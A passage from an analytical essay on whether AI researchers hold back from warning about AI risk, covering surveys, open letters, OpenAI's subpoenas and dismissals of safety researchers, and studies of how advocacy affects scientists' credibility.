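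Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar claim in May 2023, when his group published the one-sentence statement on extinction. He called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes him as saying that even AI researchers believed there were only a handful of doomers, when "many people privately would express concerns about these things".

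Hendrycks was promoting his own statement, but he was probably right about the private concern. In Katja Grace's survey later that year, where nobody had to speak publicly, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent. The survey doesn't show why these researchers had not spoken publicly. They may have feared ridicule or thought that a rough guess of 5 per cent was not worth announcing.

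Worried researchers may all keep quiet if each believes that hardly anyone agrees. A public statement with 350 signatures corrects that mistake even if its text persuades nobody, but it doesn't protect the signers from the charge. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute that Gebru founded, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

The two most famous people on the list said that they had only recently become worried. Hinton had left Google earlier that month. Fortune quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Loyalty to his employer had evidently constrained him, but he didn't report any threat from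 Google or fear of mockery. At 75, he could also afford to resign, unlike a 30-year-old researcher whose visa depends on the job.

Bengio, who had changed his mind because AI was progressing faster than he expected, worked at a university and had no such employer to protect. He told the BBC that he now felt "lost", and that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field. People may find it painful to conclude that their life's work is dangerous, and this can delay a warning even if nobody would laugh at it.

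No well-known survey has asked a broad sample of AI researchers whether they hold back from speaking about risk. The closest surveys covered other questions. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes a survey of the pause letter's earliest signers about their reasons, but all of them had already spoken. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Some quiet researchers have therefore probably not thought much about the subject, so their silence should not be taken as a sign of intimidation.

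### Contracts and the right to warn

Company agreements kept some people from speaking freely, whatever their colleagues thought of them. OpenAI asked employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company and tied these to their shares, so a critic could lose a great deal of money. After an outcry in 2024, it said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

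On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. They argued that, without effective government oversight of these companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

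Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports the main demands of the insiders' letter, which asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

About half of the signers were anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees, according to the list printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Their anonymity suggests fear, but the fear that co-signer Jacob Hilton described was of retaliation by the company, and he did not mention being called a doomer. Hilton, who had left OpenAI, credited it with changing its policy but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

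The letter's demand about confidential information is harder to grant than it sounds, because AI companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would help an attacker, and an employee may be wrong about whether a risk is serious enough to justify revealing them. But a company that makes this judgement alone has an obvious interest in deciding against disclosure.

### Subpoenas to critics

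In 2025 OpenAI demanded documents from several of its critics as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) describes how a sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's lawyer, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had worked on SB 53, California's transparency bill, and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill.

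OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who a year later wrote the study of the backlash against AI safety advocates. He said the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

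Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk, and funding that it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions. He said subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said the company was not suing Encode or Calvin, had not opposed SB 53, and had followed normal procedure in using a sheriff.

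The idea that critics secretly work for a competitor is a version of the claim about motive, and a subpoena lets the accuser search for proof. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode, which had taken a position in the lawsuit. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk paid for Encode. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered, "man I wish". Demands like these can also discourage people who never receive one, since a source may stop talking to a critic whose messages OpenAI might read.

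The subpoenas did not stop Calvin or Johnston from speaking publicly. Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed the bill, so the dispute would not distract from it, then told the story in a widely shared post. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October 2025 OpenAI had not responded. Johnston kept publishing investigations. But Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, and other small groups may have quietly decided to leave OpenAI alone.

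Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, joined the public criticism of his employer. He wrote that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his "whole career" at risk. This is good evidence that a senior employee thought criticizing the company could hurt his career, but he did it anyway.

### More than a thousand signatures and three dismissals

In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) thought it notable that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. Nine months later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The day after publication, Nolan (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories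 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

The two statements asked for different things, which explains part of the increase. The 2025 signers wanted a prohibition until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, while the employees wanted governments to have the option of slowing down. Some of the employees' bosses also signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A junior researcher takes little risk by signing a statement that the chief scientist has signed.

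Some employees went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Schulman was talking about policy, but a list of colleagues' names can also show worried researchers who think they are alone that others share their concern.

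By then critics had been calling people like these doomers, decels and cultists for three years, so the charge had plainly not silenced the profession. In September Pachocki wrote that "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. More people might have spoken, or spoken sooner, without the insults, but rapid progress in AI and the attack on Hugging Face evidently mattered more.

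On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not identify the information.

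Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter about the dismissals said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

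Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may punish a real breach of its rules more harshly when the breach embarrasses it. To judge between them, outsiders would need to see what the three had shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees not involved in safety. Neither side said that anyone had lost a job for believing that AI is dangerous, and Pachocki had stated that belief publicly and kept his job.

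The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This is plausible, since Kempner's interviewees learned what to avoid from this kind of story, but no one has measured the effect. If the researchers were right, Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside every leading company could also suffer, because even evaluators with an employee's access will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

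### Does speaking out cost credibility?

Scientists may wrongly fear that speaking out would damage their reputations. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that the public will stop believing scientists who campaign from the worry that colleagues will doubt their objectivity. Experiments have mostly tested the public's reaction.

In 2017 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed a nationally representative sample of American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The post had six versions, ranging from a recent finding to an endorsement of a particular policy. Only one, a call for more nuclear power plants, reduced the scientist's credibility, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), a summary from the journal's publisher. The controversy over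 nuclear power explains this result better than the summary's suggestion that people object when a scientist backs a specific policy. A call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power stations was just as specific and did not reduce the scientist's credibility.

*Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, also varied the subject, using flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Advocating a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The results depended partly on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Barnes and colleagues had found that an alleged conflict of interest lowers belief in a scientist's claims. Scientists therefore probably have more reason to fear accusations about their motives than any other part of the charge.

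Protest and party politics carry different risks. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* reviews an experiment in which participants found a scientist who joined protests against oil and gas drilling as credible as one who only endorsed them. But no version described a scientist who did neither, so the experiment can't show whether activism lowers a scientist's credibility. The same review cites a survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, in which liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved and conservatives' got worse.

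*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment on the effects of the journal's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature less. They also trusted American scientists in general somewhat less, so the loss of trust extended to scientists who had endorsed nobody. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not rise significantly.

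None of these studies was about AI. A scientist who describes a risk from AI, or asks for a safety rule that most Americans already support, probably has little to fear from the public, but one who demands an indefinite halt or makes the subject partisan might lose some trust.

Colleagues may be a greater danger, because they decide who gets hired, funded and published. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey of American faculty in which 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Between 4 and 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. These figures cover every kind of controversy and don't show how AI researchers treat one another.

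### Pressure on people who doubt the danger

Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated can feel the same pressures. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on every controversial conclusion in the survey. Conservatives are a small minority in American psychology, so this fits the idea that people hold back when they expect their colleagues to disagree. Expecting disagreement would have discouraged people who feared extinction at most AI conferences in 2015, but it might discourage people who don't fear it at Anthropic in 2026, because the chief executive and several other founders have publicly signed a warning. No published study has measured whether doubters there keep quiet.

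Two of the best-known critics of extinction warnings lost their jobs at Google. In December 2020 the company told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, though she says it fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, and accused her of taking confidential documents. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

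This was much like OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers. In both cases employees had raised concerns about their company's technology, and the company cited its rules on confidential information. Gebru and Mitchell thought people exaggerate what AI can do, whereas OpenAI's researchers worried that models may become too capable to monitor. An employer has the same power to dismiss either kind of critic.

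### When attacks draw people out

Some people respond to an attack by saying more. About 10 per cent of the researchers in Kempner's survey felt proud when they learned their names were on the list of suspect grants, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. "If I am attacked by these people, it's an honor," one told her. Scott Alexander similarly challenged Steven Pinker in response to being called paranoid.

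Kempner found that even the researchers whom the attack had made more determined still censored themselves, though they would have seemed fearless to anyone who had only heard them talk. She found no sign that tenure or seniority made people bolder, but she could easily have missed a difference among 82 people. In the AI dispute, most of the loudest participants are hard to punish. Hinton has retired from Google, Bengio and Pinker are eminent professors, and LeCun chairs his own company. Their willingness to trade insults is poor evidence of what a doctoral student would dare to say.
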